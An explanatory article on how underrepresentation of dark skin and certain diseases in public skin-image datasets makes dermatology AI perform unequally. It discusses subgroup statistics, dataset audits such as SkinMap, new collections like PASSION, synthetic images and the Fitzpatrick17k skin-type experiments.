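# How gaps in training data make dermatology AI work unequally across patients

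## How skin AI learns and how unequal performance is measured

Dermatology AI is software that assesses skin disease from a photograph or another optical measurement. Most current systems are neural networks. Developers train a network on a large set of labeled images, adjusting its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. Most of the images come from people with light skin, and most show one of a few common growths. Several systems have performed worse on patients and diseases missing from their training images. Researchers offer two explanations, missing skin tones and missing diseases, which are hard to separate because some skin diseases are far more common in one group of patients than in another.

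### What the systems take in and put out

The most common input to skin AI is a clinical image, an ordinary photograph of the skin. A dermoscopic image is magnified and taken through a dermatoscope, a lens with its own light that cuts the glare from the skin's surface. It shows colors and structures that the naked eye cannot see (Pham, Chan and colleagues, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, 2026). A few devices shine light into a lesion, record how much of each wavelength comes back, and classify the resulting spectrum instead of an image.

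Some systems return a ranked list of possible diagnoses, which suits rashes because dozens of conditions may explain them. Systems for cancer usually return a score for how likely a lesion is to be malignant. A threshold on that score turns it into advice to refer, biopsy or reassure.

Dermatologists use skin AI as a second reader, family doctors use it to decide whom to refer, and patients use it on their own through phone apps. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Dowie, 2025) describes a triage arrangement in which patients send in images, or a clinic photographs the lesion with a dermoscopic lens on a smartphone, and an algorithm selects which lesions a dermatologist should see. The consequences of an error depend on the setting. A dermatologist can overrule a wrong score on the spot, but a patient who gets a false all-clear from an app may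 never see a doctor.

Developers increasingly start from a foundation model, which is pretrained on very broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. According to Pham and colleagues, PanDerm's developers, for instance, pretrained it on more than two million images from 11 institutions, including dermoscopic images, whole-body photographs and microscope slides. Fine-tuning, one way to adapt such a model, means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. With or without fine-tuning, the network usually needs labels to learn a diagnosis. A biopsy-confirmed label is based on tissue that someone has examined under a microscope, but many other labels record only an expert's judgment of a photograph, which can be wrong.

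### How coverage becomes behavior

Coverage is the number of examples a dataset has for each combination of patient group, disease and image type. A large dataset can still contain no photographs of melanoma on the sole of a dark-skinned foot.

Training turns coverage into behavior through an average. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimization, scores the network's error on every training image and adjusts the network to lower the mean. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the error over a whole population as a weighted sum:

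overall error = sum over groups of (group's share × error on that group)

If a dataset has 95% light-skin and 5% dark-skin images, and a model errs on 10% of the light-skin images and 30% of the dark-skin ones, its overall error is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 30% = 11%. A developer who saw only that figure would have little reason to suspect that the model fails three times as often on dark skin. Cutting the light-skin error by one percentage point lowers the overall error by 0.95 points, while cutting the dark-skin error by ten points lowers it by only 0.5. The dark-skin error would have to fall by 19 points to lower the overall error as much as a one-point fall on light skin, so training favors light skin when it has to trade one against the other.

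*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring for English learners, shows mathematically that each group contributes to the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the network at each step) in proportion to its share of the sample.

This arithmetic matters only where the two goals compete. A large network can often fit nearly all its training images, including the rare ones, but a few examples of a disease show too little of how it will look on the next patient. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) trained networks to minimize the error of the worst-off group instead of the average error. In very large networks, good results for that group on the training data carried over to new data only when the training also kept the network from fitting its examples too closely.

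Rolf and colleagues model the error on a group as three terms:

error on group g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training images from the group and n the number from everyone. The first term shrinks as the group's own images accumulate, the next shrinks as the whole dataset grows, and δ is the error that remains however much data is added. Error falls fastest with the first images, so an extra image from a small group reduces that group's error more than an extra image from a large group reduces the large group's. If σ and the exponents are the same for all groups, the dataset that minimizes the *overall* error should therefore overrepresent the minority, so even a developer who cares only about average error has reason to collect more images of dark skin. With p = 1 the formula gives the 5% group in the example about 19% of the images, and with p = 0.5 about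 12%.

Rolf and colleagues also ran the experiment on skin lesion images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a public archive, grouping patients by age rather than skin tone. With the size of the training set fixed, overall performance at telling benign from malignant lesions worsened sharply once patients aged 55 or over supplied less than about a fifth of the images. In the fitted curves, images of older patients improved performance on younger patients, but images of younger patients did little for performance on older ones. These estimates are noisy, and the researchers caution against reading them too exactly. Giving a rare group's images extra weight, or training to minimize error in the worst-performing group, could help when one group was nearly absent from the data, but a better-composed dataset helped more.

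More images from a group do not always improve results for that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on eleven versions of each dataset. The versions were the same size, but one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. But on HAM10000, a public set of about 10,000 dermoscopic images, a model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source.

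Alloula and colleagues argue that a group's share of the training data matters when the pretrained network already represents that group's images differently from the rest. Where the representations overlap, what the network learns from one group carries over to the other. Differences in how images were made generally separated groups more than demographic traits did. It is unclear which kind of difference skin tone resembles more, because it is a trait of the patient, like sex, but also changes most of the pixels in an image, as a different camera would. The finding is a reason not to infer a performance gap from image counts alone, but a poor reason to stop collecting images, a misuse that Alloula and colleagues list as a risk.

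Uneven coverage can also teach a network the wrong cue. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) point out in *CAMEO* that if photographs of one diagnosis come more often from lighter skin, the network can treat the healthy skin around the lesion as evidence for that diagnosis. Rulers in the picture have a similar effect, because clinicians measure the lesions that worry them. In an extreme case that Attia and Mukherjee cite from Bissoto and colleagues, a classifier trained on images with the lesion erased still beat a benchmark calibrated to dermatologists.

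An imbalance in training data can grow by itself in a product that keeps learning from its users. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) simulates two groups of equal size whose members leave when the system works poorly for them. After 500 rounds of retraining, one group had almost vanished from the data, and the model's error for that group was high.

### Skin tone, appearance and the frequency of disease

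The usual label for skin tone is the Fitzpatrick skin type (FST), a six-level scale from I (lightest, always burns and never tans) to VI (darkest, supposedly never burns). The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in 1975 to choose doses of ultraviolet light for treating psoriasis in white patients (Goon, Banfield and colleagues, 2021, *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI*). It began with types I–IV, and types V and VI were added 13 years later (Forsyth, Prajapati and colleagues, 2025, *Diagnostic Disparities in Erythema Visibility*). *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* notes that the scale is inconsistent as a result, because types I–IV record how skin responds to sun, whereas V and VI record pigmentation or ethnic origin. No type measures the amount of melanin, the skin's pigment, and people in different countries apply the scale differently. Here,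 light skin means FST I–II and dark skin means FST V–VI, except where a study groups its patients differently, as Forsyth and colleagues do by comparing types I–III with IV–VI.

Skin tone matters in image classification partly because the same disease looks different on different skin. Inflammation widens the small blood vessels, which shows as redness on light skin but often looks purple, brown or gray on dark skin, or hardly shows at all. Psoriasis forms red, scaly plaques on light skin. On darker skin, Forsyth and colleagues write, the plaques are violet-brown and the scale may be the more obvious sign. Rosacea reddens a light face but may appear on a dark one as a slight darkening. A network that has learned to recognize eczema by bright red patches relies on a sign that many patients do not show.

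Doctors can also misjudge redness on darker skin, and their gradings can become the labels that AI learns from. *Considerations for Physicians Treating Skin of Color* reports that clinicians often underestimate the severity of eczema in patients with skin of color, because a standard severity score counts redness. Some specialists propose adding a point to the redness grade to compensate. *Quantifying Erythema and Skin Tone Variation in Cutaneous Rashes* calls the visual grading of redness inherently unreliable, especially on darker skin. Yet Forsyth and colleagues also describe a 2017 study by Zhao and colleagues in which redness scores for patients with darker skin varied no more than the rest of the scale. Raters agreed only slightly less about these patients than about others, though they could all have scored too low.

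Diseases also differ across racial and ethnic groups in how often they occur and where on the body they appear. The American Cancer Society's *Key Statistics for Melanoma Skin Cancer* puts the lifetime risk of melanoma in the United States at about 3% for White people, 0.5% for Hispanic people and 0.1% for Black people. Culp and Lunsford (2019), in *Melanoma Among Non-Hispanic Black Americans*, counted 1,795 cases among Black Americans from 2011 through 2015. Of the melanomas with a specified type, 46% were acral lentiginous, a type that typically grows on the palms, soles and nail beds, compared with 2% among White Americans. Acral lentiginous melanoma occurred at the same rate in both groups, 0.2 per 100,000, but made up a larger share of cases in Black Americans because they get other melanomas much less often. Of all the melanomas in Black patients, 48% were on the legs or feet.

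The condition mix, meaning the share of each disease among the patients or images in a dataset or clinic, is therefore hard to separate from skin tone. If a model misses melanomas in Black patients, its training set may have too few images of dark skin or too few images of soles. Pham and colleagues explain that clinicians assess pigment on palms and soles in relation to the ridges of the skin, while most general dermoscopic rules assume a different kind of skin. Adding photographs of dark-skinned backs and arms would increase the range of skin tones in the training set without adding any examples of soles.

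### The measures, and what moves them

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it clears. Raising one usually lowers the other. In PROVE-AI, a study that Pham and colleagues summarize, an open-source algorithm assessed 603 lesions, 95 of them melanomas. Its developers had set the threshold for flagging a lesion to catch 95% of melanomas. The algorithm's sensitivity was 96.8% and its specificity was 37.4%, so it flagged about six in ten of the lesions that were not melanoma.

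When a model returns a score, its sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold used to call a case malignant. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the model scores a random malignant case above a random benign one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Two groups can have the same AUROC but different sensitivities at the same threshold, because their scores may be distributed differently.

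Plain accuracy, the share of all cases labeled correctly, can be high even when a model ignores rare diseases. If 1% of lesions are malignant, a program that always answers "benign" is 99% accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by calculating the share of cases labeled correctly in each class, then averaging those shares. The same program would score 50%.

Patients and doctors mostly want to know how likely disease is once the AI has given its answer. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are diseased, and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that are disease-free. Both depend on how common the disease is. The table applies the sensitivity and specificity from PROVE-AI, unchanged, to a clinic where only 1% of lesions are melanomas.

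| Measure | PROVE-AI lesions (15.8% melanoma) | Same test, 1% melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Specificity | 37.4% | 37.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Accuracy | 46.8% | 38.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 22.4% | 1.5% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.4% | 99.9% |

A doctor who biopsied every flagged lesion would find one melanoma in every four or five biopsies among the PROVE-AI patients but one in every 65 at the other clinic, even though the test is the same. If melanoma is rarer among the dark-skinned patients who come to a clinic, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity on all skin tones will still give those patients many more false alarms for each cancer it finds, though its negative results will be slightly more reliable. Pham and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report predictive values at the prevalence they observed.

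A subgroup gap is the difference in a performance measure between two patient groups, and how to interpret it depends on the measure. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) separates accuracy, which changes with prevalence, from sensitivity, specificity and AUROC, which do not. A gap in accuracy may arise only because the two groups have different mixes of conditions. Sensitivity can also differ for reasons other than skin tone, if one group's cancers are at an earlier stage and look more like harmless moles.

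### Small subgroups and wide intervals

Test sets tend to be as lopsided as training sets. Imagine one that contains 120 cancers on light skin and 12 on dark skin, and a model that finds 110 and 11 of them. Sensitivity is 92% in both groups, but the dark-skin figure rests on a tenth of the evidence. A 95% confidence interval expresses the difference: it is a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of the test, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. For a proportion p observed in n cases, the Wilson interval is

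(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is about 85% to 95% when a model catches 110 of 120 cancers, but about 65% to 99% when it catches 11 of 12. A model that catches only 70% of cancers on dark skin would still find at least 11 in a sample of 12 about one time in twelve.

The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for samples this small. It gives 76% to 107% for 11 of 12, and an interval of zero width for 12 of 12, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that the formula is erratic and recommended Wilson's as one of two choices for small samples. For 12 of 12, the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 100%.

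Published subgroup results often rest on samples this small. Dowie reports that when Patel Housley and colleagues tested the chatbot model ChatGPT-4o, its sensitivity for melanoma on skin types V–VI was 43%, with an interval from 16% to 75%. The Wilson formula gives that interval when a model finds three of seven melanomas. Other fields of medicine have the same problem. In the heart ultrasound study *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), the interval for balanced accuracy spanned 21 percentage points for white patients and between 67 and 100 points, the full range of possible values, for the other groups.

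Dividing patients into finer subgroups makes performance gaps harder to measure. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for this kind of analysis, lets users combine attributes such as sex and age and set a minimum group size, because some combinations will contain very few people. Making more comparisons also increases the chance of a false alarm. Across twenty subgroups with no real differences, one will on average look significant at the usual 5% level. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* applies a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. This makes a real gap in a small group harder to detect, so "no significant difference" in such a group may mean only that the test included too few people.

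### Three checks before use

Researchers can look for gaps in the training data without running a model, by counting the images by skin type, disease and image type. Often they can't count by skin type because it wasn't reported. Dowie cites a systematic review of 232 studies of AI for skin cancer, only 1.3% of which described the patients' Fitzpatrick type. A count can show that a group is missing, but the results of Alloula and colleagues suggest that it can't predict how much worse the model will do on that group. Separate counts of skin type and disease can also both look adequate when there are no images of a particular disease on a particular skin type.

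Subgroup testing measures how a model's performance differs between patient groups. Testers run the finished model on labeled cases from each group and compare sensitivity, specificity or another measure, with uncertainty intervals. The results are direct evidence of how the model performs, provided that each group has enough diseased cases and the labels are correct.

Testing under distribution shift measures whether a model still performs well in a new setting. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, such as a different camera, a clinic with different referral habits, or a disease missing from the training set. The usual test is external validation, which uses data from a source not involved in the model's development. Pham and colleagues report that in the 2019 ISIC challenge, the best algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from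 82.0% on familiar kinds of images to 58.8% on a set designed to reflect clinical variety, and that diagnoses absent from training were particularly difficult.

A model can pass a subgroup test on its own hospital's images and do badly on all groups at other hospitals. An external test that reports only one overall figure can hide a gap between groups, as the 11% average does. Measuring subgroup performance on external data requires dark-skinned patients with confirmed disease from outside the developer's data, and such cases are scarce. Attia and Mukherjee built an external test set of 100 dark-skin images, 50 of them melanomas. If a model found 40 of those 50, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity would run from 67% to 89%.

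## What the public skin-image collections contain and leave out

Many developers train skin AI on public image collections, and researchers use the same collections to compare systems. Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021) published the first systematic review of these collections, *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*. They searched the medical literature and Google for collections that included melanoma, basal cell carcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma, the main skin cancers, and found 21 that anyone could download, with 106,950 images in all.

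About three-quarters of the images came with the patient's age, sex and the site on the body. Only 2,236 (2.1%) came with a Fitzpatrick skin type, and 1.3% with ethnicity. Of the images with a known skin type, ten showed type V and one showed type VI. None of the images with a known ethnicity came from a person of African, Afro-Caribbean or South Asian background. Fourteen datasets had a stated country of origin, and 11 of those contained images only from Europe, North America and Oceania.

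The Hospitalist (2021) reported 2,436 images with a known skin type, a figure that also appears in the review. That total combines the 2,236 individually labeled images with 200 from PH², a Portuguese dataset whose creators said only that every image showed type II or III. The Hospitalist also attributed the 106,950 images to the 21 datasets and 17 online atlases together, but they come from the datasets alone. On either count, 98% of the images had no recorded skin type, and types V and VI made up less than 0.5% of those that did.

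### How SkinMap fills in missing labels

In *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the information missing from the labels. Their audit, SkinMap, combines 29 public datasets containing 1,135,082 images, including images of rashes, infections and growths.

Gröger and colleagues standardized the information attached to each image and turned it into a short caption, such as "Benign skin lesion on right leg, male, aged 60-69." They then trained eight networks to match images with captions and three more on the images alone. Each network converts an image into a list of numbers. They joined the 11 lists and compressed them into one list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. Images that look alike and show similar conditions should have similar embeddings, whichever dataset they came from.

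The audit inferred missing skin types with a probe, a simple linear model that predicts skin type from an image's embedding. It fitted the probe to the images that already had a skin type, then applied it to the rest. It did the same for age, sex, body region and place of origin. The share of images with a skin type rose by 97.1 percentage points, so almost every skin type in the audit is a prediction.

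Gröger and colleagues tested the predictions on labeled images they had set aside and on two datasets not used to train the networks. These were Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), with 656 photographs from Stanford, and PAD-UFES-20, with 2,298 smartphone photographs from Brazil. The scores below are macro-F1, where 1 is perfect. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false positives within each class, then averages across the classes.

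| Test images | SkinMap's score for skin type | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| SkinMap's own, six types | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| SkinMap's own, grouped types | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| DDI | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The probes separate broad skin-type groups fairly well but are less accurate at identifying exact types. On the Brazilian photographs they did little better than chance, although most of their wrong answers were neighboring types. Five dermatologists labeled 150 cases and agreed with the model more often than with one another. This is a modest standard because people judge skin type inconsistently from photographs.

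### What the audit found

By these labels, FST V–VI makes up 5.8% of the images (about 66,000) but an estimated 43.8% of dermatology patients worldwide. FST II–III makes up 78.9% of the images. Children under 18 make up 3.0% of the images but an estimated 31.2% of patients. Dark-skinned children are rarer still, and Gröger and colleagues call that group "effectively empty." This is true only relative to SkinMap's million images, because SkinMap includes PASSION, a mostly pediatric African collection with many images of FST V–VI.

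About 72% of the images come from two sources, so the overall percentages mostly reflect those two sources. The 2024 ISIC challenge set has 401,059 images cropped from whole-body photographs, mainly from US institutions, and Derm1M has 412,038 images from educational material on the web.

Gröger and colleagues also matched diagnoses to International Classification of Diseases codes and tracked how many codes the collections covered each year. The number kept rising for light skin, though more slowly than before, but stayed near zero for dark skin. Some diseases appeared in only one year's releases. For example, all 325 images coded as allergic contact dermatitis from plants date from 2020.

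To measure whether new images add anything, they calculated how far each year's images lie from their nearest neighbors among all earlier images:

novelty ratio = average distance for the new images ÷ average distance for images redrawn at random from earlier years

A ratio near 1 means that the new images add about as much variety as more images like the old ones would. The collections gained more than a million images from 2017 through 2025, yet the ratio stayed close to 1 for most of that time. The main exception was 2024, when the whole-body images were added.

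The whole-body images that were the exception came almost entirely from light-skinned adults in Europe and North America, so they were novel mostly because of how clinicians had taken them. Similarly, Gröger and colleagues rank PH² among the most distinctive datasets, partly because of its tightly controlled photography, although all its images show skin type II or III. Distances between embeddings reflect differences between cameras as well as differences between patients and diseases. The plateau shows that most recent releases resemble earlier ones, but a dataset can score high on novelty without filling a gap in skin tone.

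### How far the skin-tone gap depends on the method

Gröger and colleagues defend the inferred labels on the grounds that the predicted mix of skin types closely matches the mix among images that had labels from the start. They conclude that dark skin is no more common among the unlabeled images than among the labeled ones. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probes were trained on those labeled images, and uncertain predictions tend toward the skin types that were common in the training data.

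Labeling errors could put the probes' 5.8% estimate for dark skin off by several points, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 5.8% and 43.8%. If the probes never labeled lighter skin as dark, they would have to miss 87% of the dark-skin images for the true share to be 43.8%. If they missed half, the true share would be 11.6%. If they also labeled some lighter skin as dark, the true share would be lower for the same miss rate.

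The comparison figure is less certain. No registry records the skin type of dermatology patients worldwide, so Gröger and colleagues drew on a study of outpatient visits by race, sex and age, a study of how well race predicts skin type, and population data from international agencies. The title of the second study calls race an "incomplete" predictor. The 31.2% for children seems to describe the general population rather than patients. It equals the share aged 0–17 in the World Health Organization's standard population, a reference table for comparing death and disease rates, if the 15–19 age band is divided evenly.

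A worldwide average is also the wrong target for some products. Melanoma is rare in children and much rarer in Black people than in White people, so a collection that mirrored the world's melanoma patients would still show mostly light-skinned adults. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that children are underrepresented partly because skin-cancer archives dominate the data and partly because consent rules for photographing minors are stricter. For a general dermatology product meant for worldwide use, 43.8% is a reasonable though imperfect benchmark. For a cancer detector, having enough examples of cancer on dark skin for training and testing matters more than their share of the total.

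### Datasets that overlap

External validation works only if the outside dataset is truly independent of the developer's own. Gröger and colleagues checked how different the 29 datasets really are by treating each one as a cloud of points in the embedding. They compared every pair of clouds by their Fréchet distance:

FD(a, b) = ‖μ_a − μ_b‖² + Tr(Σ_a + Σ_b − 2(Σ_a Σ_b)^½)

Here μ is the center of a cloud, Σ describes its spread in each direction, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero when two clouds have the same center and spread.

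Most pairs of collections were similar, and some were nearly identical. SkinCAP was effectively a subset of Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of about 16,600 photographs from online atlases. The ISIC challenge sets of successive years resembled one another, and the 2017 set resembled the archive of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A developer who trains a model on one collection and tests it on a similar one may report the result as external validation, even though the test is effectively internal.

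If the same photograph is in both the training and test datasets, the model may have memorized the answer. If the photographs differ but come from the same clinics, cameras and kinds of patients, the score may be valid but show little about how well the model will work elsewhere. A small Fréchet distance between the datasets does not show which problem is present. Gröger and colleagues did not rerun published validations, so the number of affected results is unknown.

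SkinMap has some of the same problems because it removes duplicates by matching identifiers, which misses photographs re-released under a new name. Its total counts both Fitzpatrick17k and the 4,000 images of SkinCAP, which drew on Fitzpatrick17k and DDI. It also lists exactly 5,619 images each for SD-128 and CAN5600, which suggests either another copy or an error in the list. DDI photographs may have entered the networks' training through SkinCAP unless Gröger and colleagues filtered them out. When they used DDI images to search for similar cases, average precision was 0.23 within DDI and 0.94 across the full atlas, a surprising difference that copies might help explain.

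Duplicates can make coverage of dark skin look better than it is. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) uses an independent audit's list of duplicates to cut Fitzpatrick17k from 16,577 images to 11,394. Among the 3,230 images that dermatologists had annotated in detail, this removed 23% of those showing light skin but 43% of those showing dark skin, leaving 242 images of dark skin.

Newer systems pool so many public collections that few remain for an independent test. *DermoGPT* (2026), for example, describes a model whose training data and benchmark draw on the same fourteen datasets, including HAM10000, Fitzpatrick17k and several collections meant to widen coverage. Even if no image is in both, such a benchmark is a poor test of how well the model would work at an unfamiliar clinic.

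### New collections

The Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN) is one of three recent collections meant to fill the gaps with images from new patients. Google researchers built it by placing advertisements in Google Search results, through which people in the United States could contribute photographs of their own skin. Contributors reported their demographic details, and dermatologists labeled the conditions. *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (2024) concludes that this method produced a diverse and representative dataset without targeting any demographic group. The method reaches people who have never seen a dermatologist, but the labels are not confirmed by biopsy. SkinMap includes 5,033 SCIN images.

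*PASSION for Dermatology* (Gottfrois, Gröger and colleagues, 2024) describes PASSION, a collection of 4,901 images of 1,653 patients from Madagascar, Guinea, Malawi and Tanzania. Local dermatologists took the images with ordinary mobile phones between 2020 and 2023, and based their diagnoses on in-person examination and follow-up. Most cases are eczema, fungal infection or scabies, and about one in nine patients also had impetigo, a bacterial infection. PASSION adds images of common diseases that cancer archives lack, on skin tones that are also mostly missing from those archives.

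Gottfrois and colleagues trained a standard network on images from 80% of the patients and tested it on the rest. It classified images as eczema, fungal infection, scabies or other conditions with a balanced accuracy of 70%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Balanced accuracy was 64% when the researchers combined the predictions for each patient's images by vote into a single diagnosis, as might happen in remote care. By skin type, it was 72% for type III, 66% for IV, 70% for V and 73% for VI.

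Other differences between patients mattered more than skin tone. Networks trained on images from only two of the three collection centers reached 61%, compared with 68% for networks trained on the same number of images from all three. A network trained only on patients over 16 reached 43%, compared with 68% for one trained on all ages. Training only on younger patients made a much smaller difference, with 66% compared with 70%. The effect of leaving out a center is hard to interpret because the centers saw different diseases. Fungal infections made up 60% of the Guinean cases but 18% of those from Malawi and Tanzania, which counted as one center.

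These results show that a network can learn four broad categories from a few thousand phone photographs of medium to dark skin, with small differences in performance between skin types. Gottfrois and colleagues did not test whether adding PASSION to an existing model's training data improves the model. The dataset has no patients with skin types I or II, so it cannot be used to measure the performance gap between light and dark skin.

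*DermaCon-IN* (Madarkar, Madarkar and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,450 images of 2,993 patients, gathered during ordinary outpatient care at clinics in South India. Its labels cover more than 240 diagnoses, 47 visible features of lesions and 49 locations on the body. Infections make up about 41% of the images and inflammatory diseases about 29%, a very different mix of conditions from that in a melanoma archive. The evidence so far consists of baseline scores from several kinds of neural network that Madarkar and colleagues trained on the images. As with PASSION, those scores don't show how much the images would help a model trained elsewhere.

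Together the three collections supply fewer than 15,000 of SkinMap's images, just over 1%, so they can barely change the overall percentages. They are valuable because they add combinations of condition and skin tone, such as scabies on dark skin.

### Synthetic images

Researchers can add images of dark skin to a collection by generating them, which costs less than finding patients. In *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias*, Shabu, Ansari and Aslam (2026) took a set of 17,728 dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive and selected 1,407 that seemed to show dark skin. They used these to fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion and produced 808 new images.

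Shabu and colleagues then trained two networks to trace the outline of a lesion, one on real images only and the other on both real and synthetic images. They tested both networks on real images only. With the synthetic images, the overlap between the traced and correct outlines rose from 0.82 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. This is the study's best evidence that training on synthetic images can help with real ones. But the result comes from a single training run, and they do not break it down by skin tone, so the gain may have come mostly from images of light skin.

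The evidence on classification is weaker. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 92.1%, but Shabu and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures are not comparable, because the baseline network was tested only on real images and the other on a mix of real and synthetic ones. AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.948. The study aimed to detect cancer, but one class combined melanoma with harmless moles and the other combined basal cell carcinoma with benign growths, so the task did not separate cancerous from benign lesions.

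The choice of dark-skin images raises a further doubt. Shabu and colleagues estimated skin tone from the individual typology angle:

ITA = (180/π) × arctan((L* − 50) / b*)

L* is the skin's lightness, b* is its position between blue and yellow, and a lower angle means darker skin. The method assigned 1,639 images to type IV, only 55 to type V and 1,352 to type VI. It is implausible that a real group of patients would have so few people with type V skin compared with types IV and VI. The program identified skin by hue, ignoring brightness, so it may have counted the pixels of large, dark lesions as skin. If it did, some of the "dark skin" that the generator learned from was pigmented lesions on lighter skin.

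Even with perfect selection, a generator trained on few images of melanoma on dark skin has little information from which to produce more. Gottfrois and colleagues warn that it might draw a melanoma on very dark skin with clearly visible redness, which would not occur in real life. No dermatologist reviewed the 808 images. The study supports using synthetic images to help outline lesions, but it has not yet shown that they narrow a gap in diagnosis.

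### What a count can predict

If a collection has no images of a disease on dark skin, researchers can't use it to measure how well a model recognizes the disease on dark skin, and a model trained on it has to extrapolate from lighter skin. But the results of Alloula and colleagues suggested that image counts poorly predict the size of a performance gap, and they may not even predict which group will do worse. In PASSION's test set, skin type VI had the fewest images (88 of 986) and the highest balanced accuracy. That score is imprecise because the group is small, and type VI was most common in Guinea, where the diseases also differed, but the results are no evidence that accuracy simply follows a group's share of the images.

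A count also doesn't reveal false cues, which are attributes a model can use to predict the diagnosis without relying on signs of disease. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that looks for these cues before anyone trains a diagnostic model. It scores each recorded attribute, such as age or image size, on utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis, and detectability, which is how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. A model is more likely to use an attribute as a shortcut if both scores are high. *Data AUDIT* (2023) tested an earlier version on HAM10000 after adding artificial marks to the images and controlling how strongly those marks were linked to malignancy.

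Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to the 25,331 training images of the 2019 ISIC challenge, with diagnoses grouped as malignant or benign. The year of collection and the original height and width of the image carried the most risk of becoming shortcuts. Networks could recover them even after the researchers resized and cropped every image, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. In a simulation, a model that relied on a shortcut this informative could lose about 0.2 in AUROC once the shortcut stopped working.

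Skin tone had a utility of 0.000, so it offered no shortcut to the diagnosis in the images the researchers analyzed. There may have been few of these images, because the researchers dropped any with a missing attribute, and public collections seldom record skin type. A model trained on them could still miss cancers on dark skin for lack of examples, and utility does not measure that risk.

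## The Fitzpatrick17k experiments on training with some skin tones and testing on others

To measure how leaving out some skin types affects a model, Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, trained networks on photographs of some skin types and tested them on photographs of the others. They first labeled the skin type in thousands of photographs, and they released the labeled collection as Fitzpatrick17k.

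### The photographs and their labels

The 16,577 photographs come from two online atlases, 12,672 from DermaAmin and 3,905 from Atlas Dermatologico. They show 114 conditions, with between 53 and 653 images of each. About 73% show diseases other than growths, mostly inflammatory ones, so the mix of conditions is very different from a skin-cancer archive's. Groh and colleagues left out 22 categories, including fungal and bacterial infections, because they were too broad, had poor photographs or covered rare inherited diseases.

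The diagnoses came from the atlases, and it is unknown whether biopsies confirmed them. A dermatologist who checked 504 randomly chosen images judged that 69.0% clearly showed the labeled condition and that 3.4% had the wrong label. Most of the rest were compatible with the label but were not enough to confirm the diagnosis.

The data-labeling company Scale AI had two to five people estimate the skin type in each image. The number of annotators depended on how well they agreed and how often each had matched a dermatologist on 312 reference images. They labeled 7,755 images as types I–II, 6,089 as types III–IV and 2,168 as types V–VI, and could not judge the other 565.

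Skin types are unevenly spread across diseases in Fitzpatrick17k. Every condition has at least one image each of types I, II and III, but 25 conditions have none of type VI. The average skin type ranges from 1.77 for one form of basal cell carcinoma to 4.25 for pityriasis rubra pilaris, a rare scaly disease.

### Training on one range of skin types

Groh and colleagues took VGG-16, a network pretrained on everyday photographs, and trained its last layers to classify images into the 114 conditions. They showed it images of rarer conditions more often because some conditions had fewer images than others. They trained one version on skin types I–II only, another on types III–IV and a third on types V–VI, then tested each on all the images of the other types. For comparison, they also trained a version on a random selection of images from all types.

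The table gives the percentage of images for which the network's first answer matched the label. Random guessing would score 0.9%.

| Trained on | Training images | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types I–II | 7,755 | – | – | 15.9 | 14.2 | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| Types III–IV | 6,089 | 10.0 | 13.0 | – | – | 21.1 | 12.1 |
| Types V–VI | 2,168 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 12.9 | – | – |
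| Random mix | 12,751 | 15.8 | 16.9 | 22.2 | 24.1 | 28.9 | 15.5 |

The networks were less accurate on skin types further from the ones they were trained on. The network trained on light skin did worst on type VI, and the one trained on dark skin did worst on type I. All the scores are far too low for clinical use, so the differences between skin types matter more than the scores themselves.

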